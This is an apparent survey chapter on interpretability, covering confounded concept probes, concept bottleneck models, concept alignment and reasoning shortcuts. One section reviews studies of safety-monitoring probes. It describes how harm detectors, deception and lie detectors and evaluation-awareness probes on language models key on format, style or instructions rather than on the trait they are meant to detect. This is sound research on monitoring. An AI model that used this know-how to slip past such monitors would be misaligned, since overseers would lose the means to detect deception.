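Nicolson and colleagues produced this error in a network whose workings they could infer. They generated pictures in which only triangles could be red, and trained the network to recognise striped triangles of any colour. It identified all 2,374 striped triangles in the test pictures, so it probably did not rely on red. Yet red had a high TCAV score, because the CAV for red was similar to the CAV for triangle and the score reflected the effect of triangles. When the researchers made all combinations of colour and shape equally likely, only stripes and triangle scored high across several layers. They recommend comparing the CAVs of related concepts before interpreting a score.

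Researchers who study language models have long distinguished information that a probe can decode from information that the model uses. Control tasks were an early safeguard against overrating a probe. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) explains that a probe can score well by memorising which words go with which label. A control task gives each word a random label and trains the same kind of probe on the random labels. If the probe does almost as well on these, its accuracy on the real labels means little. Control tasks detect memorisation, but a probe that has learned grass in place of stripes would pass, since grass is a real pattern in the data.

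Removing the direction is a more direct test. In 2021, Elazar and colleagues located a property with a probe, deleted it from the activations and measured how much the model's performance changed. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) reports that they found a probe's accuracy need not correlate with the property's importance for the task. The deletion must remove all of the intended property and nothing else. Deleting the direction (1, 0.6) would also remove some of the information about grass, and the analyst would attribute the effect of that loss to stripes.

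Tiwari and colleagues applied the idea to the parts of a single probe that reads truth from the language model Gemma 2 9B. They used a sparse autoencoder to split the probe's direction into features, then ranked the features in two ways: by their weight in the probe, and by how strongly the model's choice between "True" and "False" depended on them. The top 100 features in the two rankings had only 12 in common. The researchers then removed features while the model, instructed to deceive, judged factual statements. Removing features that ranked high on both lists changed 13–27% of the answers, depending on how many were removed. Removing an equal number that ranked high only in the probe changed 6%, and removing random features changed 1%. On statements not used in the rankings, the gap between the "both lists" and "probe only" features was narrower, at 12% against 8.5%.

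A model's activations can encode the direction of causation even when its yes/no answer fails to express it. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) shows this by pairing each question about whether one thing causes another with the same question reversed. The two questions use nearly the same words, so a probe can't separate them by topic or vocabulary. Counterfactual pairs like these are among the better safeguards against a confounded probe, because each pair differs only in the property of interest.

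The best direction for detecting a concept may not be the best for steering the model. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) tested a series of directions for truthfulness and sentiment, from a classifier-like one to the difference in means. The best directions for detection and steering differed in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, and steering worked best with directions closer to the difference in means. In the worked case, the difference in means was also the direction that included the most grass. A strong steering effect is therefore no evidence that a direction carries only the named concept.

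Ramaswamy and colleagues raise a related doubt about image explainers. One method explained the scene class "bathroom" using the concepts toilet, shower, countertop, bathtub and screen door, but each was harder to learn from a network's features than "bathroom" itself. The median detection score, out of 100%, was 7.6% for the concepts in a standard collection and 37.5% for the scene classes they were supposed to explain. If a network can recognise bathrooms more easily than toilets, it probably doesn't recognise bathrooms by first finding a toilet. It could still combine many weak signs of toilets and showers, so these concepts may still contribute.

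### Language-model probes that learned the wrong trait

Probes on language models are candidates for safety monitoring, so it matters what they detect. *False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) trained probes to separate harmful requests from ordinary ones. The probes were more than 98% accurate on new texts from the same collections. But a simple classifier that counted words and short phrases usually exceeded 95%, so a classifier could match most of the labels without any representation of harm.

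Wang and colleagues then made the harmful requests harmless while keeping their form, turning "How to make a bomb" into "How to make a bread". The probes flagged 63–92% of the results as harmful. When the researchers changed the phrasing too, the probes correctly classified 83–100% as harmless. The probes also flagged 40–80% of innocent questions containing alarming words, such as how to "kill a Python process", and missed at least 56% of the harmful requests in collections they had not been trained on. The training data contained no harmless requests in the style of harmful ones, so the labels did not penalise reliance on style. These results don't show that the models lack a representation of harm.

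Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, tested a remedy for this kind of error. Earlier researchers had trained probes to detect whether a model's activations distinguish a test from ordinary use, typically by comparing benchmark questions with casual chats. Devbunova varied purpose and format separately, to produce four groups of prompts, and measured how many prompts in each group a probe on Llama 3.1 8B classified as tests:

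| Prompts | Usual training | Training on all four groups |
|---|---|---|
| Tests in benchmark format | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Tests in casual format | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Ordinary use in benchmark format | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| Ordinary use in casual format | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The usual probe had learned to recognise the format. Training on all four groups, so that format no longer predicted the label, almost eliminated the error. This is strong evidence that the usual probe relied on format, but weaker evidence that the new training fixed the problem. The casual "tests" all came from one collection of dialogues and the casual chats from another, and the new probe was trained and tested on prompts from the same sources, so it may have learned to tell the collections apart.

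Truth is harder to isolate, because it usually coincides with what a model has been trained or told to say. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) analyses the extreme case, in which the true answer and the prescribed answer are always the same in the training examples, so training a probe on either label gives the same probe. When the model has been told to deceive, the two sets of labels are opposite, so a probe's AUROCs for truth and for the prescribed answer add up to 1. A probe that seems to fail at detecting truth may therefore be detecting the prescribed answer very well.

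Existing lie detectors can track something other than truth. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight earlier probes on three sets of texts in which truth conflicts with something that normally accompanies it. In the first set, the model is told to put the answer to a sum in square brackets. For 7 + 6, the right answer appears as "(13)", which breaks the instruction, and the wrong answer as "[11]", which follows it. In the second set, the false answer is more likely than the true one. In the third, the model plays a character who privately holds a false belief. Each of the eight probes failed on at least one set.

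The researchers then took a training set of elementary facts and added answers that conflict with instructions. The new probe passed all three tests, which is encouraging because its training directly addressed only one of the three confusions. It was also the best at separating true from false answers when models played characters such as flat-earthers. Untested properties that tend to accompany truth may still mislead it.

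An older finding shows why such tests need variety. Levinstein and Herrmann found that probes trained to recognise true statements did badly on negated ones, and concluded that the probes had probably learned something that was only correlated with truth in the training set. *Representation in large language models* (2025) accepts the concern but argues that probes remain useful, because a successful probe still shows that the activations carry information correlated with the property, and the failure of every probe is evidence that the information is absent.

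The wording of a prompt can influence a direction as much as the examples do. In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026), directions for the same concept agreed far less across different prompt wordings than across separate halves of the examples with the same wording. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) attributes 70.6% of the variation in performance across 2,000 deception probes to the system prompt, the standing instructions given to a model. Adding examples under the same wording can't remove this dependence, but averaging over several wordings can reduce it.

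*Rift* (2026) reports that a deception probe trained only on English examples perfectly separated lies from honest answers in Russian, Chinese, Spanish and German, even when the prompts were matched in length. The probe can't have relied on English vocabulary, but a probe that detected something else present with lies in all five languages, such as an instruction to lie, would transfer just as well. Testing in other languages therefore doesn't replace tests that separate truth from the features that usually accompany it.

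## How concept bottleneck models are trained on labels, and what that gains

A network explained post hoc may not use the labelled concept at all. A concept bottleneck model removes that doubt because its task head receives only the concept scores. The labels shape the model itself, and their influence depends on how the builder trains the concept predictor and the task head.

### From attribute classifiers to a bottleneck

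Forerunners of concept bottleneck models were already using labelled attributes as a step between an image and an answer in 2009. In *Attribute and Simile Classifiers for Face Verification*, Kumar, Berg and colleagues (2009) trained a yes/no classifier for each of several describable traits, such as gender and age. They used the results as a compact description of a face to decide whether two photographs show the same person. The effort of labelling was already a concern, and their second method needs no labelling by hand because it compares regions of a face with those of particular reference people.

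Lampert, Nickisch and Harmeling applied attributes to animals in the same year. Parikh, Kovashka and colleagues (2012) list this work among the first to use attributes for zero-shot transfer, which means recognising a class without having seen any examples of it. For instance, a system with detectors for "striped" and "hoofed" could pick out zebras from a description alone.

Koh and colleagues introduced a simple way to build the same structure into a modern neural network. They resize one layer to have one unit per concept and add a loss that trains each unit to match its label. The layers up to and including that one form the concept extractor g, the later layers form the task head f, and the model's answer for an input x is f(g(x)). For knee x-rays, a standard image network produces ten concept scores and a small three-layer network turns them into a grade. For birds, the head is a single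 layer that computes a weighted sum of the 112 concept scores for each species.

The design also applies beyond images. Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring What Matters* that it describes "typed decision models", in which a language model answers a fixed list of questions and a rule turns the answers into a decision.

### Three ways to train the two parts

Each training example consists of an input x, its concept labels c and the correct answer y. One loss, L_C, measures how far a predicted concept is from its label, and another, L_Y, measures how far the predicted answer is from the correct one. Koh and colleagues compared three ways of combining them, with all sums running over the training examples:

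- **Independent:** g minimises Σ L_C(g(x), c), and f separately minimises Σ L_Y(f(c), y).
- **Sequential:** g is the same as above, and f then minimises Σ L_Y(f(g(x)), y).
- **Joint:** f and g together minimise Σ [L_Y(f(g(x)), y) + λ Σⱼ L_C(gⱼ(x), cⱼ)], where j runs over the concepts.

In the independent scheme, the head learns from the true concept labels, so it can use only the information they contain. The extractor receives no signal from the task. The drawback is that after training, a head that learned from 0s and 1s has to work with predicted scores such as 0.7.

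The sequential scheme removes the mismatch by training the head on the predicted scores. The head can compensate for the extractor's errors, for example by giving less weight to a concept the extractor often gets wrong. It can also use any pattern in the scores that helps with the task, even if the true labels don't contain it. The extractor still learns only from the concept labels.

In joint training, errors in the answer also change the extractor. If a slightly higher score for "black wing" helps to separate two species, training can raise that score, and λ sets the penalty for departing from the label. With λ close to 0 the result is an ordinary network, and with a very large λ it approaches the sequential model. Koh and colleagues used λ = 1 for the x-rays and 0.01 for the birds. The penalty for the birds is stronger than it looks, because it is summed over 112 concepts, which gives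 them a combined weight of about 1.1.

### One x-ray, followed through

Suppose that a simplified task head grades arthritis from three concepts, each scored from 0 to 3:

grade = 0.2 + 0.4 × bone spur + 0.5 × joint space narrowing + 0.1 × hardened bone

For one knee, the extractor gives scores of 2, 1 and 1, so the grade is 0.2 + 0.8 + 0.5 + 0.1 = 1.6. A radiologist sees on the x-ray that the supposed spur is a flaw in the image. She sets its score to 0, and the head recomputes the grade as 0.2 + 0 + 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.8. She can also use such an intervention to measure how much the original grade depended on the narrowing. Restoring the spur and setting the narrowing to 0 would give 1.1, which is 0.5 below the original grade.

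The correction doesn't affect the other scores. If the same flaw also made the narrowing score wrong, that error remains until she corrects it too. An intervention also doesn't predict what would happen to the patient. Koh and colleagues give the example of swelling that accompanies arthritis without causing it. Correcting the model's swelling score could improve the predicted grade, even though reducing the swelling would not cure the arthritis.

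### Accuracy with and without the bottleneck

The original experiments used 36,369 knee x-rays and the collection of labelled bird photographs. In the table below, x-ray error is the root-mean-square error on a scale from 0 to 3, and the other columns show the share of wrong predictions.

| Model | X-ray grade | Bird species | Bird concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 0.240 | 0.034 |
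| Sequential | 0.418 | 0.243 | 0.034 |
| Joint | 0.418 | 0.199 | 0.031 |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 0.175 | 0.093 (linear probe) |

On the x-rays, the bottleneck slightly improved predictions. This task suits the method unusually well, since radiologists use the same features to assign the grade. The labels were also tied to the grade because radiologists had scored most of the features only in people who had arthritis in at least one knee at some visit, and Koh and colleagues followed earlier researchers in entering zeros for everyone else.

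Concept bottleneck models lose accuracy on the bird data, though joint training recovers most of it. Koh and colleagues also trained a fourth kind of model, an ordinary network that had the concept labels as an additional training target but didn't have to base its answer on the concept predictions. Its species error fell to 0.162, the lowest of all the models, so the labels helped and the bottleneck caused the loss of accuracy. But correcting this model's concept predictions can't correct its answer, because the answer doesn't depend on them.

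On birds, the concept error is about 0.03 for the bottleneck models and 0.093 for the probes. "Absent" labels outnumber "present" ones by about nine to one on average, so a detector that always predicted "absent" would have an error of roughly 0.10. The F1 score is more informative because it ignores correctly predicted absences. It is 0.92 for the bottleneck models and 0.77 for the probes. Labels also need enough positive examples to be useful. The researchers dropped eight of the 18 available x-ray features because each was absent from at least 95% of the images, and including them made the predicted grades less accurate.

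Concept labels can also reduce the number of examples that a model needs. With about a quarter of the x-rays, the sequential model matched an ordinary network trained on all of them. On birds, the joint model had only a slight advantage when data were scarce, and the other two did worse than the ordinary network throughout. Koh and colleagues offer a partial explanation from a simple case in which every relationship is linear. There, with a very large training set, the independent model's excess error (the part that better training could remove) relative to an ordinary model's is at most:

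((k/d) × σ_Y² + σ_C²) / (σ_Y² + σ_C²)

Here k is the number of concepts, d the number of input values, and σ_C² and σ_Y² the amounts of noise in the concepts and in the answer. With 10 concepts, 1,000 input values, and noise of 1 in the concepts and 9 in the answer, the bound is (0.09 + 1) / 10, or about 11%. Concept labels thus save the most data when there are few concepts and their labels are more reliable than the answers. Labeling can also take little extra work, if a doctor who is already reading an x-ray only has to note a few more features.

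In a final test, the researchers pasted each bird onto a new background. Each species had its own type of scene during training, and the researchers shuffled these pairings at test time. The ordinary network misidentified 63% of the birds, compared with 48–50% for the bottleneck models. This is probably because many species share a concept such as "black wing", so it appears against many backgrounds in training and the model is less likely to associate it with any one of them. Even so, the bottleneck models' concept error was about twice as high as on the original photographs, and Koh and colleagues don't expect every set of concepts to protect against changes in background.

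Later comparisons support the claim of competitive accuracy only for some datasets. *CBM-Bench* (Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues, 2026) tested six bottleneck models on three datasets. Some models pass forward soft concepts (continuous scores or richer representations), and others pass forward hard concepts (yes/no values).

| Collection | Ordinary network | Soft concepts | Hard concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
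| CUB (birds) | 73% | 70–74% | 72–73% |
| Pascal-Part | 89% | 80–83% | 52–70% |
| PartImageNet | 77% | 71–75% | 9–10% |

The accuracy gap has closed on birds, at least with the image network tested, but not on the other two collections. *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues, 2026) lists the gap among the method's fundamental limitations. PartImageNet has only 40 concepts for 158 classes, and a model given the true yes/no values of all 40 reaches 12% class accuracy. The soft models reach 71–75%, so most of their class accuracy must come from something other than those values, even though they predict the concepts with 98–99% accuracy.

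The bottleneck can also help a lot when the concepts determine the answer exactly. Skirzyński and colleagues tested models on checking pictures of completed Sudoku boards, with one concept for each row, column and block. The models had to be right on 99% of the boards they judged, and could refer a board to a person when their confidence was too low. An ordinary network judged 3% of the boards, and a standard bottleneck model judged 80%. The researchers suggest that the ordinary network struggled because it had to learn the whole rule at once, without labels for the 27 rows, columns and blocks.

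### Corrections in simulation

Koh and colleagues tested interventions by replacing predicted concepts with their labels, to simulate corrections by an expert who made no mistakes. On the x-rays, correcting two of the ten concepts reduced the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. They corrected the concepts in a preset order, starting with those whose correction helped most on separate validation data. On birds, they corrected related attributes together, such as all the wing colours, and took the groups in random order. Accuracy rose substantially, but only after they had corrected several groups.

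The effect of corrections also depended on the training scheme. On the x-rays, the independent model was slightly worse than the others before any corrections and the best once all ten concepts had been corrected, as expected, because its head had learned from true labels. A joint model trained on the x-rays with λ = 0.01 predicted concepts so far from their labels that correcting them slightly increased the error.

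Correcting concepts was more complicated on birds, because the sequential and joint heads receive raw scores with no fixed upper or lower limit. To mark a concept as present, the researchers set its score to the 95th percentile of that concept's scores in training. Converting the scores to probabilities first made corrections work better, but raised the joint model's initial error from 0.199 to 0.224.

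*Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports a similar trade-off. As more random groups of concepts were corrected, the accuracy of soft joint models dipped markedly partway through. Models with hard concepts started with lower accuracy and improved slowly over the first few corrections, but eventually reached high accuracy.

A busy expert will correct only a few concepts, so later researchers looked for ways to get more from each correction. In *Interactive Concept Bottleneck Models*, Chauhan, Tiwari and colleagues (2022) choose which concept to ask about next separately for each image. Their method favours concepts that the model is unsure about and that would change its answer, and it can account for how much each label costs to obtain. With five questions, it improved accuracy by 5–10% over competing methods on birds, chest x-rays and knee x-rays.

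These gains may be hard to achieve in practice. For one bird photograph, the method queried the colour under the tail, which was in shadow, and the shape of the wings, which were closed. A person looking at the photograph might not know either. The simulation had both values because its labels describe the species, not the individual photograph. Koh and colleagues had tried to avoid this problem by using the true value only for visible parts of the bird.

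In *Learning to Intervene on Concept Bottlenecks*, Steinmann, Stammer and colleagues (2024) present a model that stores its past mistakes with their corrections and automatically applies a stored correction when a new input produces similar activations. They used independent training because the method relies on corrections improving the answer. Reusing corrections raised accuracy on altered bird photographs from 65% to 69%, while retraining the model on the corrections reached 75%. These corrections also came from the labels.

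Skirzyński and colleagues tested what happens when the corrector makes mistakes. The task was to sort pictures of cartoon robots into two types, and the concepts were exactly the body parts that defined those types. An ordinary network was 88% accurate, and a bottleneck model was 84.5% accurate before any corrections. The simulated expert and the language model in the table each answered about 80% of the concept questions correctly.

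| Corrector | Up to 1 concept | Up to 3 concepts | All uncertain concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 91.8% | 91.8% | 92.0% |
| Simulated expert | 88.6% | 86.6% | 86.0% |
| Language model | 83.9% | 83.5% | 83.6% |

With the simulated expert, one correction was better than many, presumably because further answers replaced correct predictions with wrong ones. The language model's corrections gave no benefit because its mistakes were mostly about whether the robot had knees, the concept that most often needed correcting. A corrector's average accuracy is therefore a poor guide to its usefulness. When the concept set lacked a relevant feature, even perfect corrections did not make the bottleneck model outperform the ordinary network, and with automatically generated concepts they usually made the models worse.

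### Corrections by people

Koh and colleagues hoped that a radiologist working with a bottleneck model might do better than either alone, but said that this would need careful human studies, which came late. In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) asked 12 people with expertise in dermatology to judge ten skin images each, with help from a model that was right on 70% of them. The seven participants who used sliders to change the concept scores were 78.6% accurate, and the others were 78.0% accurate.

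On images where participants made corrections, they agreed with the model's original answer 66% of the time, compared with 82% on images they left uncorrected. Furby and colleagues interpret this as evidence that making corrections kept people from trusting the model too much. It could equally mean that people made corrections when they already disagreed with the model.

In a second study, 104 people, mostly university staff and students, played blackjack with advice from a model. Seeing the concepts, such as the total value of the player's hand, improved their play compared with seeing only the recommended move. Changing the concepts brought no significant further gain. A more serious problem for the simulations is that people's corrections usually made the concept scores more accurate but not the model's answers. The exception was a deliberately weakened blackjack model, which had more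 errors to correct.

These studies were small, and the dermatology study had no group working without the model. Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026) provide much stronger evidence in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* They randomly assigned 705 participants to four levels of support. In one study, participants tried to spot fraudulent emails, using concepts such as "time pressure". In the other, they tried to tell two species of sparrow apart, using concepts such as "striped chest". Each participant judged ten items, and the model got eight of them right.

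| Support | Emails: people's accuracy | Sparrows: people's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Model's answer | 81% | 79% |
| Answer and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Answer and concepts that people can change | 83% | 83% |

Concepts did not give a statistically significant overall improvement over the model's answer alone in either study. They did help with emails the model had misclassified, where people who saw fixed concepts were 68% accurate, compared with 55% for those who saw only the answer.

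People mostly used corrections as intended. In the sparrow study they changed 33% of the wrong concept values and 5% of the right ones, compared with 22% and 9% in the email study, where the concepts are more subjective. About a third of those who could change concepts never did. Excluding them raised accuracy on sparrows to 86%, compared with 79% for the answer alone, a difference that was just statistically significant. The people who chose to interact may have been more motivated, although Bogani and colleagues note that the same exclusion made no difference for emails. They conclude that bottleneck models help most when the task feels difficult, the concepts are easy to see and people use them. That is plausible, but the two studies differed in several ways, so comparing them can't show which condition mattered.

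The sparrow study also used only six concepts, and the researchers had checked by hand that each was visible in every picture. Using a model with 112 concepts and unchecked labels would take much more effort.

### What high concept accuracy was taken to mean

Some benefits of concept labels depend more than others on whether the model's concepts match what its user understands by them. Labels can save data or improve accuracy as long as they help predict the answer. Correcting a concept's value works only if the head responds sensibly to the true value, which independent training encourages directly. But a radiologist who reads "bone spur: 2" without checking the image relies on the extractor having found a bone spur.

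Koh and colleagues took high concept accuracy as a sign of this shared meaning, though they warned that skewed data can inflate that accuracy. Their x-ray results are a second reason for caution, because replacing the three-layer head with a linear one made interventions less effective while task and concept accuracy stayed about the same. The researchers could not explain why.

The warning about skewed data has turned out to matter. Most of the bird models that Alshami and colleagues tested had a concept accuracy of 95–96%. But on synthetic pictures of birds in which one attribute had been replaced by another that the species doesn't normally have, the models detected the new attribute only 28–34% of the time, which is worse than chance. Alshami and colleagues suggest that the models had memorised a typical list of attributes for each species, which training on majority-vote labels would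 reward. On ordinary photographs, a model that identifies the species and outputs its usual attributes can score as well as one that detects each attribute in the image.

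## What matching the labels guarantees, and what it does not

The bird models had high concept accuracy but failed on the synthetic pictures. Labels do not determine what else a concept's value may vary with, or what happens for combinations of properties that nobody has labelled.

### Turning one knob at a time

Marconato and colleagues describe the missing requirement with an imaginary control panel. Each knob sets one property of a picture that a person can name, such as the size or brightness of a disc, and a display shows the machine's concepts as numbers. The person turns one knob and watches the display. If a number changes with the size knob in a way the person can predict, they can call that number "size". Marconato and colleagues call this name transfer, and they define alignment as the condition that makes it possible.

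The network receives only the picture, but the properties determine the picture, so each machine concept Mⱼ is indirectly a function of the properties G₁, G₂ and so on. The concepts are aligned if each one has the form

Mⱼ = μⱼ(Gᵢ, Nⱼ)

where Gᵢ is a single property with a name, Nⱼ is random noise, and two conditions hold:

- **D1:** as long as Gᵢ stays fixed, changing any other property leaves Mⱼ unchanged.
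- **D2:** when Gᵢ increases, the average value of Mⱼ always moves in the same direction.

The definition allows several concepts to depend on the same property, as when a model stores a temperature in both Celsius and Fahrenheit. It also allows correlations in the data. If most large discs are bright, an aligned size score will tend to be high for bright discs, but it won't change when someone changes only a disc's brightness.

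D1 is equivalent to disentanglement, the goal of the methods that Locatello and colleagues tested. It is not enough for name transfer. Suppose that three machine concepts give these values for discs of five sizes, whatever their brightness:

| True size | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept A | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 |
| Concept B | 30 | 10 | 50 | 20 | 40 |
| Concept C | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

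All three meet D1, but only A meets D2. Concept B fully determines the size, but the disc grows as the value rises from 20 to 40 and shrinks as it rises further to 50, which is unintuitive. Concept C gives the smallest and largest discs the same value. A concept such as "size plus brightness" has the opposite problem. It meets D2 because it always rises with size, but breaks D1 because it also rises with brightness.

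Perfect accuracy on the training labels secures neither condition. Suppose that every training disc has brightness 0.5 and a size of 1, 2 or 3. Both of these functions match every size label exactly:

M = size + 2 × (brightness − 0.5)

M = size − (size − 1)(size − 2)(size − 3)

The first function breaks D1 as soon as the brightness changes. The second breaks D2 because it gives −2 for a disc of size 4. Held-out discs from the same collection would not reveal either fault, because they have the same brightness and the same three sizes. The second function is contrived, but the first represents a common situation in which some property never varies during training, so training does not constrain how the model responds to it.

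Labels for every combination of properties would remove this freedom, at least for a model that fits them all exactly. Most collections cannot include every combination. The 112 yes/no attributes in the bird data allow more than 10³³ combinations, but no real bird has most of them, and the dataset contains only 11,788 photographs.

Some properties can't change separately even in principle. Heating a piece of metal also changes its colour, and a person who knows this would expect the machine's colour concept to change along with its temperature concept. Other properties come in groups, such as the two coordinates of an object's position, which a model might store as a distance and an angle. Marconato and colleagues therefore extend the definition to blocks of concepts. A model may mix concepts within a block if a person can follow the mixture, but it may not mix concepts from different blocks.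 User studies would have to determine how much mixing people can follow, so this version of D2 is less exact than the original.

Alignment also doesn't have to hold everywhere. A model that explains whether apples are ripe needs a colour concept that is right about red, but how the concept treats blue doesn't matter. Requiring only partial alignment is more realistic, but users then have to know where the concept stops being reliable.

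### Leakage as a failure of alignment

If a concept responds to something besides its own property, a second model may be able to recover that information from the concept's scores. Marconato and colleagues turn this into a measure of leakage. Take a model with concepts for shape and size, and a new task whose answer Y depends only on an object's position. The experimenter varies the position independently of shape and size, finds the best possible predictor of Y from the concept scores, and compares it with the best predictor that ignores them:

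Λ = (best average log-likelihood with the concepts) − (best average log-likelihood without them)

A predictor's log-likelihood on one example is the logarithm of the probability it gives to the right answer. If Y has two equally likely values, a predictor without the concepts does best by giving each a probability of 0.5, so its average log-likelihood is −1 in base 2. If the concept scores let a predictor give one answer a probability of 0.8, and that answer is correct 80% of the time, the average is about −0.72. The leakage Λ is the difference between the two averages, about 0.28 bits.

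Position must vary independently of shape, because if squares usually appeared on the left, a perfect shape concept would help predict position in ordinary pictures without any leakage.

The main theorem is that aligned concepts have Λ = 0. Scores that meet D1 depend only on shape, size and independent noise. If position varies independently of all of these, the scores carry no information about position or any answer computed from it, so no predictor can use them to do better than guessing. The proof does not use D2, so concepts B and C above would not leak either. Being free of leakage is therefore a weaker property than being aligned.

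The preprint also argues in the other direction, that zero leakage means the concepts contain no information about the excluded properties. This step contains an error. It relies on the data-processing inequality, which states that computing one quantity from another cannot add information. Since Y depends on the concepts' scores only through the position, the inequality gives

I(M; Y) ≤ I(M; position)

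where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. The preprint has the inequality the wrong way round. In the correct direction, zero leakage for one task leaves room for information that this task doesn't need. A size score that is slightly higher for objects on the left would show no leakage if the task were to tell top from bottom, but it would if the task were to tell left from right. The theorem about aligned concepts has its own proof and still stands. In practice, a leakage test can convict a concept but can't acquit it.

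### Sprites away from the centre

Leakage can be large even when every training example has correct labels for the named concepts. Marconato, Passerini and Teso (2022), in *GlanceNets*, demonstrated this with dSprites, a collection of generated pictures of small white shapes on a black background. They trained a bottleneck model's concepts with full labels for shape, size and rotation, on pictures in which the sprite was almost exactly in the centre. They then moved the sprites and fitted a simple classifier to the concept scores, to predict an answer that depended only on position. (The main text defines the answer by distance from a fixed point, and the appendix by which of two opposite corners the sprite is near.)

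The leakage was 80%, where 0% means guessing and 100% means perfect prediction. The labels were all correct, but the position hardly varied in training, so training with them never penalised a size score that changed with position. A concept can therefore meet D1 on the training pictures and violate it on others. The test moved the sprites far outside the range of the training data, and a smaller shift might produce less leakage.

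GlanceNets are the researchers' proposed remedy. Like a concept bottleneck model, a GlanceNet predicts its answer from a weighted sum of labelled concepts. It adds a decoder, which tries to rebuild the picture from those concepts and some extra unnamed numbers that the task head never receives. The training loss has four parts:

- the error in the rebuilt picture
- the error in the answer
- a penalty on internal numbers that stray from a simple distribution with one cluster for each class, which encourages different numbers to represent different properties
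- the mismatch between concepts and labels

After training, a GlanceNet rejects an input if the input's encoding is too far from the centre of every cluster, or if the decoder reconstructs the input badly. Each limit is set so that 95% of the training pictures pass, so the two checks together can reject up to 10% of them.

To test alignment, the researchers varied the share of labelled training pictures from 1% to 100% on dSprites, on images of objects held by a robot arm, and on photographs of celebrities. They measured whether each machine concept helps a linear model predict only one true property. GlanceNets scored higher than ordinary bottleneck models in 13 of the 15 comparisons, by up to 15 percentage points on dSprites. Task accuracy was similar in 14 of the 15. The celebrity photographs were a harder test, and the researchers used only the 10 of 40 attributes that ordinary bottleneck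 models could fit well. Neither kind of model did well when 1% of those photographs were labelled.

To study leakage, they also repeated an earlier experiment with handwritten digits. The models learned concepts for "4" and "5" from pictures of only those two digits. A linear classifier then used the concept scores to sort the other eight digits into odd and even.

| Model | Leakage, digits | Leakage, sprites |
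|---|---|---|
| Ordinary bottleneck | about 28% | 80% |
| GlanceNet without refusal | about 30% | 98% |
| GlanceNet | about 2% | negligible |

The middle row, which matters most, shows that the extra training that improved alignment on familiar pictures did not reduce leakage on unfamiliar ones, and on sprites the leakage was higher. Nearly all of the benefit came from refusing inputs. The full model rejected about 85% of the unfamiliar digits, and the researchers scored each rejection as a random guess, so a model that refused everything would have had no leakage. They did not test an ordinary bottleneck model with the refusal step added, which might have done about as well. Refusing is still a sensible response to an input that the concepts can't describe, but it doesn't remove the extra information from the scores.

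GlanceNets also assume that the properties can vary independently, although the digit experiment worked despite breaking this assumption. They are designed to align with the properties that generate the pictures, which may differ from the concepts a user has in mind.

### When answers have to stand in for missing labels

Because annotation is expensive, a builder may label only some concepts, or only some examples, and rely on the task answers to supervise the rest. In some neuro-symbolic models, a neural network predicts concepts and a fixed logical rule computes the answer from them. These models are usually trained without even partial concept labels.

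The rule can give the right answers from wrong concepts, a failure known as a reasoning shortcut. *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts* (Marconato and Teso, 2023) linked these shortcuts to the optima of the training loss. A model with a shortcut already has the lowest possible loss, so further training does not push it to change.

*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example of adding two handwritten digits. There are two training pairs, a 4 with a 5 (answer 9) and a 3 with a 2 (answer 5), and the network reads each picture separately. It could get both answers right by reading all four digits correctly, or by reading the 4 as 3, the 5 as 6, the 3 as 1 and the 2 as 4, because 3 + 6 = 9 and 1 + 4 = 5.

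There are many other possibilities. Ten ways of reading the first pair add up to 9, and six ways of reading the second add up to 5, so 60 assignments fit the answers and only one is correct. Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, make this count general. Let g be the true concept values of an example, α(g) the values that the network assigns, and β the rule. An assignment fits if

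β(α(g)) = β(g) for every combination g in the training data

A label for concept i in some example adds the condition αᵢ(g) = gᵢ. Other remedies add conditions of their own. Training on a second task, such as multiplication, requires the same concepts to give the right products too. Requiring a decoder to rebuild the picture forces the network to give different digits different values. In the small example, these conditions leave the following numbers of assignments:

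| Training information | Assignments that fit |
|---|---|
| Two sums | 60 |
| Sums, with different values for different digits | 36 |
| Sums and products | 4 |
| Sums and a label for the 4 | 6 |
| Sums and labels for the 4 and the 5 | 6 |
| Sums and labels for the 4 and the 2 | 1 |

The choice of labels matters as much as their number. Once the 4 has a label, the sum determines the 5, so a label for the 5 adds nothing. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) explains the general pattern by tracing shortcuts to symmetries in the constraints. It notes that when groups of concepts never occur together in a constraint, a model can swap values within one group without affecting another.

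Better-chosen answers can also replace labels. A pair of 2s with the answer 4 forces the network to read each 2 correctly. If the training data include every digit paired with itself, the sums alone rule out all shortcuts, provided the network reads each picture the same way.

Partial labels can be more misleading when a single picture contains several concepts. Marconato, Vergari and colleagues consider a car that must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light. Suppose annotators mark red lights in every picture but never mark pedestrians. When there is no red light, the right answer is "stop" only if there is a pedestrian, so the model has to get the pedestrian concept right. At a red light, the answer is "stop" whether or not there is a pedestrian, so the pedestrian concept can take any value. A model could report no pedestrians at every red light and still match all the labels and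 answers.

The error becomes dangerous if engineers reuse the concepts in an ambulance that is allowed to pass red lights in an emergency. The red-light labels leave four of the 27 assignments that fit the driving answers alone. To rule out the three wrong ones, annotators only need to mark pedestrians in the pictures with red lights, where the driving answer gives no information about pedestrians.

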